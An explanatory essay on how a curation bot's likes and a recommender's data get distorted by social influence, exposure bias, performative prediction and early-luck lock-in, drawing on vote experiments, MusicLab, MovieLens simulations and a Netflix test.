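The first person to see a comment with the artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first person to see an untreated one. Treated comments had final scores 25% higher on average. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) adds that they were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the mean was 1.9. A 25% increase is about half a point for an average comment, so the effect on the most successful comments matters more than one would expect from the average.

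Artificial down-votes attracted further down-votes, but even more up-votes from people who seemed to think the comment deserved better cancelled these out. Friends of the author were especially quick to add to an up-vote and to counter a down-vote, which suggests that who wrote a comment influenced how people responded to its score.

An artificial vote can draw more people to vote or change how they vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could separate the two effects because they observed the same users many times. Artificial votes brought in more votes. They also changed the proportion of up-votes within groups of users, and the researchers found little sign that the votes had merely attracted more positive people, so at least some viewers had changed their opinion.

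These results are much milder than a full cascade. In the basic model, a vote either changes nothing or makes everyone after it ignore their own impression, and favourable and unfavourable votes have equal influence. Here most viewers apparently kept judging for themselves. MIT News reports that up-votes attracted more up-votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". A feed of striking pictures is arguably closest to "fun", so the effect of the count on a bot like Archillect could be small.

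Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar experiment with posts on Reddit. A random up-vote increased the final score by 11% on average and made a score of at least 2,000 about 25% more likely. A random down-vote reduced the final score by 5%, so later votes did not fully offset it. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, had asked in MIT News whether the positive bias in the 2013 experiment was specific to that site, and the Reddit result suggests that it may have been. However, Reddit also uses votes to rank posts, so an extra vote can change how many people see a post as well as what they think of it. These figures therefore do not isolate the effect of the count itself.

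In a more recent experiment, *How many others have shared this?* (2022), participants scrolled through an imitation social media feed. Some saw random numbers of likes and shares on the posts, and others saw no numbers. The numbers made it harder to predict which posts people would share, much as an earlier experiment with music downloads had found. They also made sharing more discerning, which in misinformation research means favouring true posts over false ones. Random numbers could not have shown which posts were true, so seeing a count does not seem to simply replace a person's own judgement. Less predictable sharing still makes a bot's data noisier, though.

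### What could keep likes informative

The collapse at π = q is sharp only if all followers are equally good judges. Suppose instead that 80% of a bot's followers form impressions that are right 70% of the time, and the other 20% form impressions that are right 90% of the time. With a reputation of 0.6, everyone judges for themselves, so 74% of followers like a good post and 26% like a bad one. With a reputation of 0.8, the less reliable judges like everything, but the better judges still withhold likes from posts that look bad to them, so 98% like a good post and 82% like a bad one. The gap shrinks from 48 points to 16. If the noise stays the same, the bot needs nine times as many posts to measure the gap with the same relative precision.

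In 2000 the economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen studied the original model, in which people learn from each other's choices, and worked out the general condition under which a crowd can settle on the wrong choice for good. The condition is that there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. Without one, someone will eventually have a signal strong enough to go against the crowd, so a mistaken crowd will not last. For a bot's followers, this means that some likes may remain informative however high the bot's reputation is, but fewer of them as it grows.

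The strength of an impression also depends on the post. Nearly everyone will be sure that a broken or offensive image is bad, but few will be as sure that a photograph is decent rather than excellent. A trusted bot's likes may therefore still show which of its posts are failures long after they have stopped showing which of its successes are best. This fits the experiments, in which names and scores influenced people but didn't stop them from judging.

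Another possible safeguard is that an account should lose its reputation if its posts get worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades are fragile because they rest on the information of a few early people, even if millions have since joined in. In the example with π = 0.8, one public criticism as reliable as a single follower's impression would reduce the belief to 0.63, which is below q, so followers would start to judge for themselves again. But followers may have built up their trust over thousands of posts. At π = 0.95 it would take three such criticisms, so a cascade based on reputation can be less fragile than the kind the theory describes.

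Followers can also notice a decline on their own, since they see the pictures even when they like them automatically. If the share of good posts falls from 80% to 50%, the share that makes a good impression on a follower with q = 0.7 falls from 62% to 50%. A follower would need to see about 70 posts to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. Someone who saw one in twenty of Archillect's posts would see that many in ten to twelve days. This assumes followers keep track of their impressions. If they judge the account by how many likes it gets, they may not notice at all, because automatic likes keep the count high.

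Even if reputation corrects itself, this only partly restores the bot's signal. If 80% of an account's posts are good, its reputation should be 0.8, and likes will then be uninformative even though nobody has made a mistake. Likes will show the bot which posts are good only after the posts get worse and the reputation falls below 0.7. The bot can then improve, but it loses that information again as its reputation recovers. This negative feedback may stop the feed from becoming very bad, but a bot that learns only from likes would tend to hover around 70% good posts, with its quality limited by how well its followers can judge a picture at a glance.

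A like may also express loyalty without any judgement of the post. People can use likes to thank an account, encourage it or show that they belong to its audience. In the experiment with hidden names, viewers tended to up-vote people who had up-voted them, and names accounted for 45% of that tendency. This looks more like an exchange of favours than an estimate of quality. A bot that does not like its followers' posts would not receive such favours, though its followers may be loyal for other reasons.

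A steady number of loyal likes, such as the 500 per post in the earlier example, does not change how the posts rank. But loyal followers have no reason to stop when the posts get worse, because they were not liking posts because they thought them good. If loyalty is the main source effect, the bot can still learn which of its posts are better, but its operator cannot rely on falling likes to show that the whole feed is getting worse.

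## Learning from data that the system's own choices produced

Besides the source effect (likes from loyal followers), a bot's own influence contaminates the data it learns from in three main ways. The bot gets no results for images it did not post, the exposure of its new posts depends on how well its earlier ones did, and its posts can change what people like.

### Missing results, unequal exposure and changed tastes

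A bot can make a mistake permanent if it stops collecting results for the options it rejects. Suppose it posts one image for each of two keywords, "fog" and "sphere", and from then on posts only the keyword with the higher average like rate. On average, 6% of viewers like a fog image and 4% like a sphere image. If the first sphere image gets 7% by luck and the fog image gets 6%, the bot keeps posting spheres, but their average soon falls below 6% and it switches to fog. If instead the first fog image gets 3% by bad luck and the sphere image gets 4%, the bot drops fog and probably never collects the results that would correct its estimate. The bot therefore corrects overestimates but usually not underestimates. If each image has 1,000 viewers and its like rate also varies by a random shock common to those viewers, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the first sphere image would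 beat the first fog image about 12% of the time.

If a user has not clicked on an item, they may dislike it or may never have seen it, and a recommender system's records don't distinguish between the two. Chen and colleagues call this exposure bias. Some researchers call it "previous model bias" when an earlier version of the system decided what to show.

Archillect was partly protected from this feedback loop because it could learn from other people's posts that a style was popular, without posting that style itself. But it expanded its keyword search only from keywords that already gave good results, so it would have learned little about subjects far from the ones it started with.

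Unequal exposure distorts the data on images that the bot does post. Suppose the platform's ranker shows a post to more people if it resembles the account's past successes. Comparing like rates instead of like counts corrects for this only if widely shown posts reach the same kinds of people as other posts, but wider exposure often brings in strangers. If 8% of a bot's regular viewers and 2% of strangers like an image, and the ranker shows it to 1,000 regulars and 9,000 strangers, its like rate is 2.6%. An image shown only to regulars, 5% of whom like it, will look almost twice as good, even though regulars like it less.

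Changed tastes are harder to classify as an error. If followers come to enjoy fog because the bot has posted it for months, their likes are sincere, and they would still like it in a test that hid the account name and like count. The data accurately reflect what followers enjoy now, but they are poor evidence that fog was the right choice originally, since months of spheres might have made followers just as fond of spheres.

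### Five kinds of feedback loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by the part of an automated decision system that its decisions affect. They identify five kinds, which cover the cases in the 24 papers they checked, many of them about fairness, but they do not claim that the list is complete. Baumann (2025) uses the same classification in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

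Their typical decision is about a person, such as a loan applicant. A curation bot chooses images and gets reactions from followers, so the match in the last column is approximate.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example for a curation bot |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who remains in the population | Followers who dislike the selection leave |
| Individual | What people are actually like | Followers acquire a taste for what the bot posts |
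| Feature | The recorded facts used for prediction | A keyword's past like count rises because its images got more exposure |
| Machine-learning model | Which results enter the training data | The bot has no likes for images it rejected |
| Outcome | The result itself, before the system records it | An image gets likes because the bot's name is on it |

Missing results are a machine-learning model loop, and changed tastes are an individual loop. Unequal exposure is an outcome loop when extra exposure raises a new post's like count, and it is also a feature loop if the bot then uses that count to predict how similar posts will do. The earlier example, in which sphere-lovers gradually replaced everyone else, is a sampling loop.

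The loops need different remedies. Results for rejected images would help with a machine-learning model loop, and a better measure of popularity would help with a feature or outcome loop. Neither would undo an individual loop, because its measurements are already correct.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The system recommended an item to a user if it predicted that the user's interest was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it retrained after every round. Average interest was 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other, except in the feature loop, where it was 0.5 in both.

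In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the machine-learning model loop, the system started with no useful information. It soon predicted the more interested group well but took much longer with the less interested group, because it seldom recommended the item to them and so seldom got results from them.

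In the feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, but the new data it collected corrected the error. A feedback loop is therefore not harmful in itself. All these results follow from Pagan and colleagues' assumptions about how users would respond, so they are not evidence of how common each loop is on real platforms.

### A simulation of repeated retraining

A system can make people's choices more alike even if nobody's tastes change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. They call it algorithmic confounding when a system learns from behaviour that its own recommendations influenced.

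Each user had a fixed utility for each item, between 0 and 1, that depended on how well the item's attributes matched the user's preferences. At every step, each user chose one item they had not chosen before, based on how much they expected to enjoy it and its place in their list. The nth place had a weight of n to the power −0.8, so an item in tenth place had to seem about six times as enjoyable as the top item to be equally likely to be chosen.

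Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the list:

- by popularity, meaning how many users had already chosen each item
- by content filtering, which matches the attributes of items to those of a user's past choices
- by social filtering, which relies on the choices of people the user is connected to
- by matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's choices
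- at random
- by true utility, an ideal order that no real system could know

The paper uses two training schedules. In the first, users saw only new items in random order for 50 steps, the system trained once, and another 50 steps followed. In the second, this starting period lasted ten steps, and the system then retrained at each of the remaining 90 on all the data so far. The results are averages over ten random seeds, each of which generated a separate community. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, but both schedules add up to 100.

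To measure how alike users' choices had become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen, a ratio known as the Jaccard index. If two users have each chosen 50 items and have ten in common, the index is 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should share some items, so the researchers subtracted the index that the same pairs would have had with ideal recommendations. A positive result means users' choices were more alike than their tastes warranted.

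After a single training, the systems made users slightly more alike than the ideal recommendations did, but the excess faded. With repeated retraining, the excess kept growing for every system except the random one, with no matching gain in utility. This excess also appeared when the researchers paired users at random. In that comparison, ordering by popularity had the strongest effect and content filtering the weakest.

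Users who did worse than they would have with ideal recommendations also tended to share more items with other users than their tastes warranted, but this does not show that the overlap caused the loss. Someone with unusual tastes would share few items with anyone under ideal recommendations. If a system misjudges that person and recommends what others chose, the same mistake lowers their utility and raises their overlap with other people.

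The two schedules also differ in more than retraining. The system that trained once could recommend only items from the first 50 steps. Users never chose the same item twice, so they gradually used up its best suggestions, while new items continued to reach them at random. This may partly explain why the excess faded. The retrained systems also had 90 steps in which to influence users, while the system that trained once had 50.

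### What the simulation assumes

Utilities stayed fixed in the simulation, so changed tastes cannot explain the result. Users knew on average 98% of an item's utility in advance and did not react to the system's reputation or to visible counts, so the system could influence them almost entirely through the order of the list. The simulation therefore isolates the effects of missing results and unequal exposure, and suggests that together they are enough to make people's choices too alike.

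The popularity system is the closest to a curation bot, because it gives all users the same list and ranks items by how many people chose them. But its users could look further down the list and also saw new items in random order, while a bot's followers get only what it posts. For a bot with a single stream, the relevant finding is that a system can keep retraining on more data without serving people any better, rather than that users became more alike.

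In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation with general-purpose software for studying recommender systems. They ran 400 trials, instead of ten, for each system and training schedule, and each trial lasted 100 steps. Again, repeated training made users much more alike than a single training did, and random recommendations had about the same effect as ideal ones. The graphs did not match the originals exactly.

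The number of trials makes this confirmation look stronger than it is. Lucherini and colleagues worked from the published description without asking for the original code, and found several points unclear, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance. They tried different readings and chose the one whose results came closest to the original. This shows that the finding can be reproduced under a plausible reading, but not that it holds under all of them. They also reported no results for utility, so their work does not test the claim that users gained nothing from becoming more alike.

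### Predictions that change what they predict

In Chaney's simulation, the system's recommendations changed what users chose, which changed its data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

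In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source, and training looks for the settings θ that minimise a loss, a number measuring how wrong the predictions are. In performative prediction, the source depends on the settings in use. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears when a system uses θ. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

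In each round, the system chooses the settings with the smallest average loss ℓ on the data Z that its previous settings produced. If this process settles, it reaches a stable point, where the settings are the best ones for the data they produce, so retraining no longer changes them.

A stable point is not always the optimal point, which has the lowest loss once the effect of the settings on the data is taken into account. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the actual probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. The stable point is θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the actual probability are both 75%. The optimal point is θ = 0.33, where the forecast is 83% but heads comes up only 77% of the time. The second forecast is biased, but its average squared error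 is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because exaggerating the probability of heads makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if the data do not respond too strongly to the settings. In the theorem, the response is ε, the largest distance the data distribution can move for each unit of change in θ. The condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

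where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β limits how fast its slope can change, both with the settings and with the data. Strong curvature keeps the best settings from moving far when the data shift. For squared error on a single estimate, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. A change in the estimate must then change the average outcome by less than the estimate itself changed.

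*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if the loss is not curved enough or not smooth enough, or if the response is too strong. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A bot could alternate similarly if it filled the feed with last week's favourite keyword, drove that keyword's like rate down, dropped it, and then found that followers liked it again.

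### Two accurate estimates in the wrong order

A bot's estimate of how popular a keyword is can influence that popularity through the hour at which it posts. Suppose followers like all images more readily in the evening, and the bot gives more evening slots to keywords with higher estimates. The observed like rate for a keyword is then

$$r = a + b\,\theta$$

where θ is the bot's current estimate, a is the like rate without any help from the schedule, and b is the strength of the estimate's influence. If the bot replaces its estimate with the observed rate after each round, and b is between −1 and 1, the estimate settles where the two are equal:

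$$\theta^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

The distance from this stable point is multiplied by b each round, so the general condition for stability here is that b lies between −1 and 1. If b were 0.9, the like rate would still settle, but only after dozens of rounds, and at ten times the unassisted rate.

Suppose that, without an evening boost, 4% of viewers like images with the keyword "portrait" and 3% like those with "neon". The evening raises both rates by the same amount, but the bot's schedule keeps portraits mostly at fixed hours and lets neon images move freely. The estimate therefore influences portraits weakly (b = 0.2) and neon images strongly (b = 0.6). The bot starts with correct estimates of the rates without the boost.

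| Round | Estimate for portraits | Estimate for neon | Error in predicting neon's next like rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00% | 3.00% | 1.80 points |
| 1 | 4.80% | 4.80% | 1.08 points |
| 2 | 4.96% | 5.88% | 0.65 points |
| 3 | 4.99% | 6.53% | 0.39 points |
| 4 | 5.00% | 6.92% | 0.23 points |
| Stable point | 5.00% | 7.50% | 0 |

The two keywords tie after one round, and neon is ahead after the second. At the stable points, the bot predicts that 5% of viewers will like portraits and 7.5% will like neon images, and both predictions are correct. But if the bot posted both at the same hour, the like rate for portraits would still be one percentage point higher.

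The order reverses only because the schedule affects the two keywords unequally. If b were 0.5 for both, the estimates would settle at 8% for portraits and 6% for neon, which would double the gap but keep portraits ahead. With b at 0.2 for portraits, neon overtakes them only if its b exceeds 0.4.

The same equation would also fit if the hour made no difference and followers grew fonder of neon images the more of them they saw. The bot would record the same figures, so the like rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases. But 7.5% would now correctly measure how much its followers enjoy neon images, and it is debatable whether the order would be wrong at all. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, the schedule creates an outcome loop and the growing fondness creates an individual loop.

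Looking for the optimal point instead of the stable one would not help the bot either. If the loss is the squared error in predicting whether each viewer will like a post, the optimal estimate for both keywords is zero. An estimate of zero gives the images no evening slots, so fewer people like them, and likes are easy to predict when almost nobody likes a post. The loss for neon would be 0.03 at an estimate of zero and about 0.07 at the stable point. An optimal point in this theory is where the prediction loss is lowest, which may be a poor outcome for the people concerned.

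Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the settings affect the data only weakly and the loss has suitable properties. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimum, and one in which retraining converges on the settings with the highest loss. Convergence is therefore little evidence that a system's settings are good.

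### Why accuracy does not reveal contamination

In the example with portraits and neon, the bot's prediction error was largest when its estimates matched the unassisted like rates, and it fell to zero when the estimate for neon was two and a half times too high. An operator who watched only the error would conclude that the bot was steadily improving. The same happened in the outcome loop that Pagan and colleagues simulated. A recommendation raised the probability of a click by 20%, and withholding one lowered it by 20%. The system started with unbiased predictions of users' interest, but retraining on the altered clicks left them about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

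*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) looks for prediction rules that shape outcomes and still produce valid forecasts. If such rules exist, a valid forecast shows only that the prediction matched the outcome, not that the forecaster had no influence on it.

Testing a system on data it did not train on does not solve the problem if those data come from the same loop. Chaney and colleagues point out that such tests favour systems similar to the one running when the data were collected. The bot's archive would contain many neon images, mostly from the evening, with a like rate of 7.5%, and portraits with a like rate of 5%. A rival program that chose more portraits would score worse on this archive, even if followers would prefer its choices at the same time of day. Chaney and colleagues expect a similar effect in data from MovieLens, a research website that recommends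 films by comparing users' ratings, where methods that work in the same way will probably score better than they deserve.

Checking a bot's accuracy is still useful, because consistently wrong predictions show that it hasn't learned even how followers react to its current choices. But to measure how much the bot's posting schedule affects its like rate, the operator has to change the schedule, for example by assigning some posting hours at random.

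### Measuring the influence outside simulations

How much this matters for a real bot depends largely on the size of b, which the theory does not supply. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results with real credit records, but they simulated how loan applicants would respond to the bank's decisions. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) reviewed mathematical models of how recommender systems and their users influence each other. Most of that work is about anticipating or controlling the effects on society, and Dean and colleagues see room for more research that monitors the influence in practice.

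*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses real data from Germany's public employment service rather than from a content platform. If the service predicts that someone is at high risk of long-term unemployment, it is more likely to offer them training, which may help them find work sooner and so make the prediction wrong. The paper derives limits on how badly a model can do on new data when its predictions have already changed part of the sample. These limits depend on the sample's size and on the share of people in it who responded to the predictions.

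The paper's other example is a navigation app whose forecasts lead drivers to change their routes. The company can count those drivers, but a curation bot has no equivalent count, because a like that depended on the image appearing in the evening looks the same as any other.

Some kinds of influence also take longer to measure than others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes decisions that affect a particular person's outcome from decisions that shift the data for a whole population. The effect of a bot's posting hour on a single image is like an individual outcome, and an operator could estimate it from a few weeks of posts at random hours. A gradual change in what all followers like is a population shift. Randomising the hours would not detect it, since every follower has already seen months of the same feed.

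## How early luck becomes lasting popularity

A bot's feed can end up dominated by whatever happened to do well first, even if followers' tastes never change. Early popularity, even if gained by luck, brings more exposure and so more popularity. This process, called self-reinforcement, can happen when no option is better than any other.

### Two equal keywords

Suppose a bot posts images for the keywords "fog" and "sphere", and every post earns 100 likes. The bot starts with one post of each, then picks each new keyword at random, with a probability equal to that keyword's share of all the likes so far. The first pick is equally likely to be fog or sphere. If it is fog, fog leads by 200 likes to 100, and the next post has a two-thirds chance of being fog.

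This is a Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. In the original version, someone draws a ball from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

After two picks, the chance that both were fog is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both were spheres is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. The same pattern holds for any number of picks, n. A particular order with k fog posts and n − k sphere posts has a probability of k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so

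$$P(k \text{ fog posts among } n) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Every possible number of fog posts is equally likely, so in the long run fog's share of the feed is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. In 40% of runs, one of the two keywords ends up with over 80% of the feed. The split is closer than 60 to 40 in only 20% of runs.

The first few picks matter most. The first pick raises the leading keyword's share from 50% to 67%, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point. In half of all runs, the first three picks are the same keyword, which then has a 94% chance of keeping a majority in the long run. If the bot started with ten posts of each keyword instead of one, the chance that either keyword would end up with over 80% of posts would fall from 40% to about 0.3%.

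This luck lasts because the bot chooses keywords by total likes. Both keywords average 100 likes a post throughout, so a bot that compared averages would favour neither.

### When attention is not proportional to popularity

In the urn, a keyword with 60% of the likes gets 60% of the new posts on average. A more general rule gives fog, with F likes against S for spheres, the next post with a probability of

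$$\frac{F^{\gamma}}{F^{\gamma}+S^{\gamma}}$$

where γ (gamma) sets how strongly popularity attracts attention.

| γ | Chance of the next post if fog has 60% of the likes | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | The keywords return to half each |
| 1 | 60% | The shares settle, but could do so anywhere |
| 2 | 69% | One keyword takes over |

The leader's lead tends to grow if its chance of getting the next post is higher than its current share, and to shrink if that chance is lower. When γ is 2 and the bot starts with one post of each keyword, there is a 54% chance that it never again posts the keyword it passes over in its first pick.

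Ranked lists can make attention more than proportional to popularity, because people look mainly at the top. Boredom has the opposite effect, as when the followers tired of spheres. Choosing some posts at random also weakens the link between popularity and attention.

When attention is proportional, the better of two keywords eventually wins, but a bad start can delay this for a long time. Suppose fog images earn 60 likes each and sphere images 50, and the bot has posted 10 fog images and 48 spheres. Spheres lead by 2,400 likes to 600. Fog's likes grow by about 6% in the time that spheres' likes grow by 5%, so fog's likes must grow 4,096-fold (4⁶) to catch up. At Archillect's posting rate, that would take about two years. If γ were 2, spheres would most likely stay ahead permanently.

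Ignoring old results speeds this up. A bot that divided each day's posts according to the previous day's likes alone would increase the ratio of fog likes to sphere likes by about 20% a day and close the same gap in about eight days. But when two keywords are equally good, nothing keeps their shares stable under such a bot, so they drift at random until one disappears. This takes about 180 days on average if the bot makes 130 random picks a day and starts with an even split. Genetic variants disappear by chance in the same way in small populations.

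### Lock-in by selection

Early luck can also last without any tendency for likes to attract likes. Suppose two keywords average 60 and 50 likes per post, with a standard deviation of 20. A bot tries each once and from then on posts only the winner. The difference between the two results has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 28.3, so the chance that the worse keyword wins is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-10}{28.3}\right) \approx 0.36$$

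This is lock-in by selection because, as in the earlier example with like rates, the bot gets no more results for the keyword it dropped. The risk falls to 24% with four trials of each keyword, 13% with ten and 4% with twenty-five.

When the worse keyword wins a single trial, it wins by a seemingly clear margin, about 65 likes to 45 on average. Its later posts will average only 50 because the first was lucky, but an operator might attribute the decline to bored followers.

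The bot typically won't switch back even if it keeps updating the winner's average, because that average settles near 50 while the loser's record stays at 45.

The urn process and lock-in by selection can produce similar feeds, but they need different remedies. Using averages instead of totals would stop the urn process but would not help with lock-in by selection, because a bot can detect an unlucky first result only by trying the rejected keyword again.

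### Eight versions of the same music market

Observing a single feed cannot show how it would have turned out with different early luck. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market several times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

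Two experiments ran one after the other, each with about 7,000 participants. In each, the site randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned about 700 to each of eight "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds had the same songs, every song started with no downloads, and random assignment made the participants similar across worlds.

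The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads, and its quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds.

In the first experiment, songs averaged only about 17 downloads per world, so the worlds would have differed somewhat even if nobody had looked at the counts. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of one world, and used these for comparison.

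In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. It was also less predictable when people could see the download counts. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of downloads, than in the first, where each participant saw them in a random order. The stronger effects may therefore come from the songs' positions as well as the counts, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Also, 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

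Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, and middling songs varied most in rank. Some of this variation may come from the measure of quality, because the independent group averaged only about 33 downloads per song in the first experiment. The comparison between worlds does not use this measure, so it is unaffected.

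Inequality remained fairly stable as more people took part. This is more consistent with songs' market shares settling than with a single song taking over, at least over 700 participants. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and reviews. However, a curation bot's followers see its posts one at a time rather than in a list of 48 songs. The platform ranker more closely resembles the sorted list.

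### Retraining on recommended films

Recommender systems can turn popularity into further exposure without showing anyone a popularity count. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated this in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), using about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, a system trained on 80% of the data and recommended a list of films to each user. The simulated users accepted some of the films, and the simulation added those choices to the data for the next round.

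The researchers compared two personalised methods with one that recommended to each user the most popular films they hadn't seen. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and fewer different films were recommended overall. The change was greatest for one of the personalised methods, which had started with a relatively wide selection. The fall in the number of films is the firmer result, because a film's measured popularity rises with every rating it gains, and some of the increase in average popularity may therefore reflect the growing amount of data.

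Their mathematical argument is short. If the recommended films are more popular than the average in the data by an amount θ, and users accept K of them, the average popularity in a data set of size D rises by

$$\frac{K\theta}{D+K}$$

With a million ratings, 50,000 acceptances and a θ of 20, the average rises by about 0.95. The next round starts from this higher average, so its recommendations become more popular too. But the argument assumes, without proof, that θ stays positive in every round.

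The simulated users also accepted films based only on their rank in the list, so nobody turned down a popular film because it didn't suit them. The simulation therefore shows how the data would change if people chose this way, but not how far real users' own tastes would limit the effect.

### What a higher rank does on Reddit

In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues studied Reddit's r/popular feed, which collects trending posts from across the site and, like a curation bot's stream, shows everyone the same ranking. The researchers recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for about 11 months, until February 2023, and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. To estimate the effect of a change in rank, they compared posts that had moved up with posts that had not, at moments when their rank, age, title and comment history were similar.

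Moving up at least one place increased a post's rate of new comments by about 8%, and moving up at least five places increased it by about 10%. The rate dropped sharply below rank 80. Comments also affected rank. Posts with more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up by the next snapshot and about 12% lower odds of moving down.

These results suggest that the loop exists but that each pass through it has only a small effect. If a post has a 10% chance of moving up in the next two minutes, an 11% increase in the odds raises that chance to about 11%. Moving up brings 8% more comments, so the expected gain in comments is less than a tenth of one per cent. The effect can build up, because posts kept the same rank for seven or eight minutes on average and the process then continued. In the experiment with artificial up-votes, even one early vote had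 a lasting effect.

A post loses the advantage of early luck as it ages. The sampled posts stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average. Other things being equal, a post twice as old as another had 39% lower odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. But a bot can make this brief advantage permanent if it records the post's high score and then chooses similar images.

The data are observational, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded factor may have influenced both rank and comments. Breaking news, for example, could both raise a post's rank and draw comments. The estimates also do not measure how much a higher rank affects votes, which are closer than comments to the likes that a curation bot counts.

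### Why better recommendations spread out viewing on Netflix

Researchers can test directly whether a recommender system concentrates attention by comparing people who have one with people who don't. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, describe a large test of this kind at a North American retailer. Recommendations increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular products more, so overall sales became less diverse. Such field tests were very rare among the 123 papers they surveyed. They also point out that some products would be more popular than others in any case, because they are better, cheaper or appeal to more people, so an unequal market is not in itself evidence of a loop.

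An experiment on Netflix found a change in the opposite direction. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced during the test.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all titles' shares. The index is 0.01 if 100 titles have equal shares, and it rises as a few titles get larger shares. The improvements lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, which is roughly like going from 100 equally popular titles to 106 for recommendations and 101 for plays.

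Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles mainly to the next 45%, and viewing of the least popular half barely changed. Viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%.

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which the system recommends a hit whenever it cannot identify the title a person would enjoy most. Suppose 30 people would prefer a moderately popular film, but the system identifies this preference in only 15 of them and recommends a hit to the rest. If a better algorithm identifies it in 18, three more people get the film instead of a hit. Titles in the least popular half gain little because the system has too little data on them and few people would rank them first.

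All the researchers worked at Netflix, which has an interest in showing that its recommendations help people find a wider range of titles. Still, the assignment was random, the sample was huge, and none of the improvements was designed to favour moderately popular titles. A more important limitation is that both groups used recommender systems trained on viewing that earlier recommendations had influenced. Both groups were therefore part of a feedback loop, and the experiment only compared better algorithms with older ones. Viewing may have become more concentrated in both groups during the 60 days, but more slowly in the group with the better algorithms.

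The explanation also depends on personalisation, but a curation bot posts the same images to all its followers, however accurately it predicts their tastes. In the earlier example of followers split between architecture and fashion, a more accurate bot that maximised likes would drop fashion sooner.

### The diversity paradox

Recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making the group's choices less varied overall. Suppose ten people each buy a different product, and a recommender system then leads them all to spend half their money on coffee. Each person now buys two products, but coffee makes up half of all sales. Some studies have found this pattern, known as the diversity paradox, while others have found that recommendations narrow what individuals choose.

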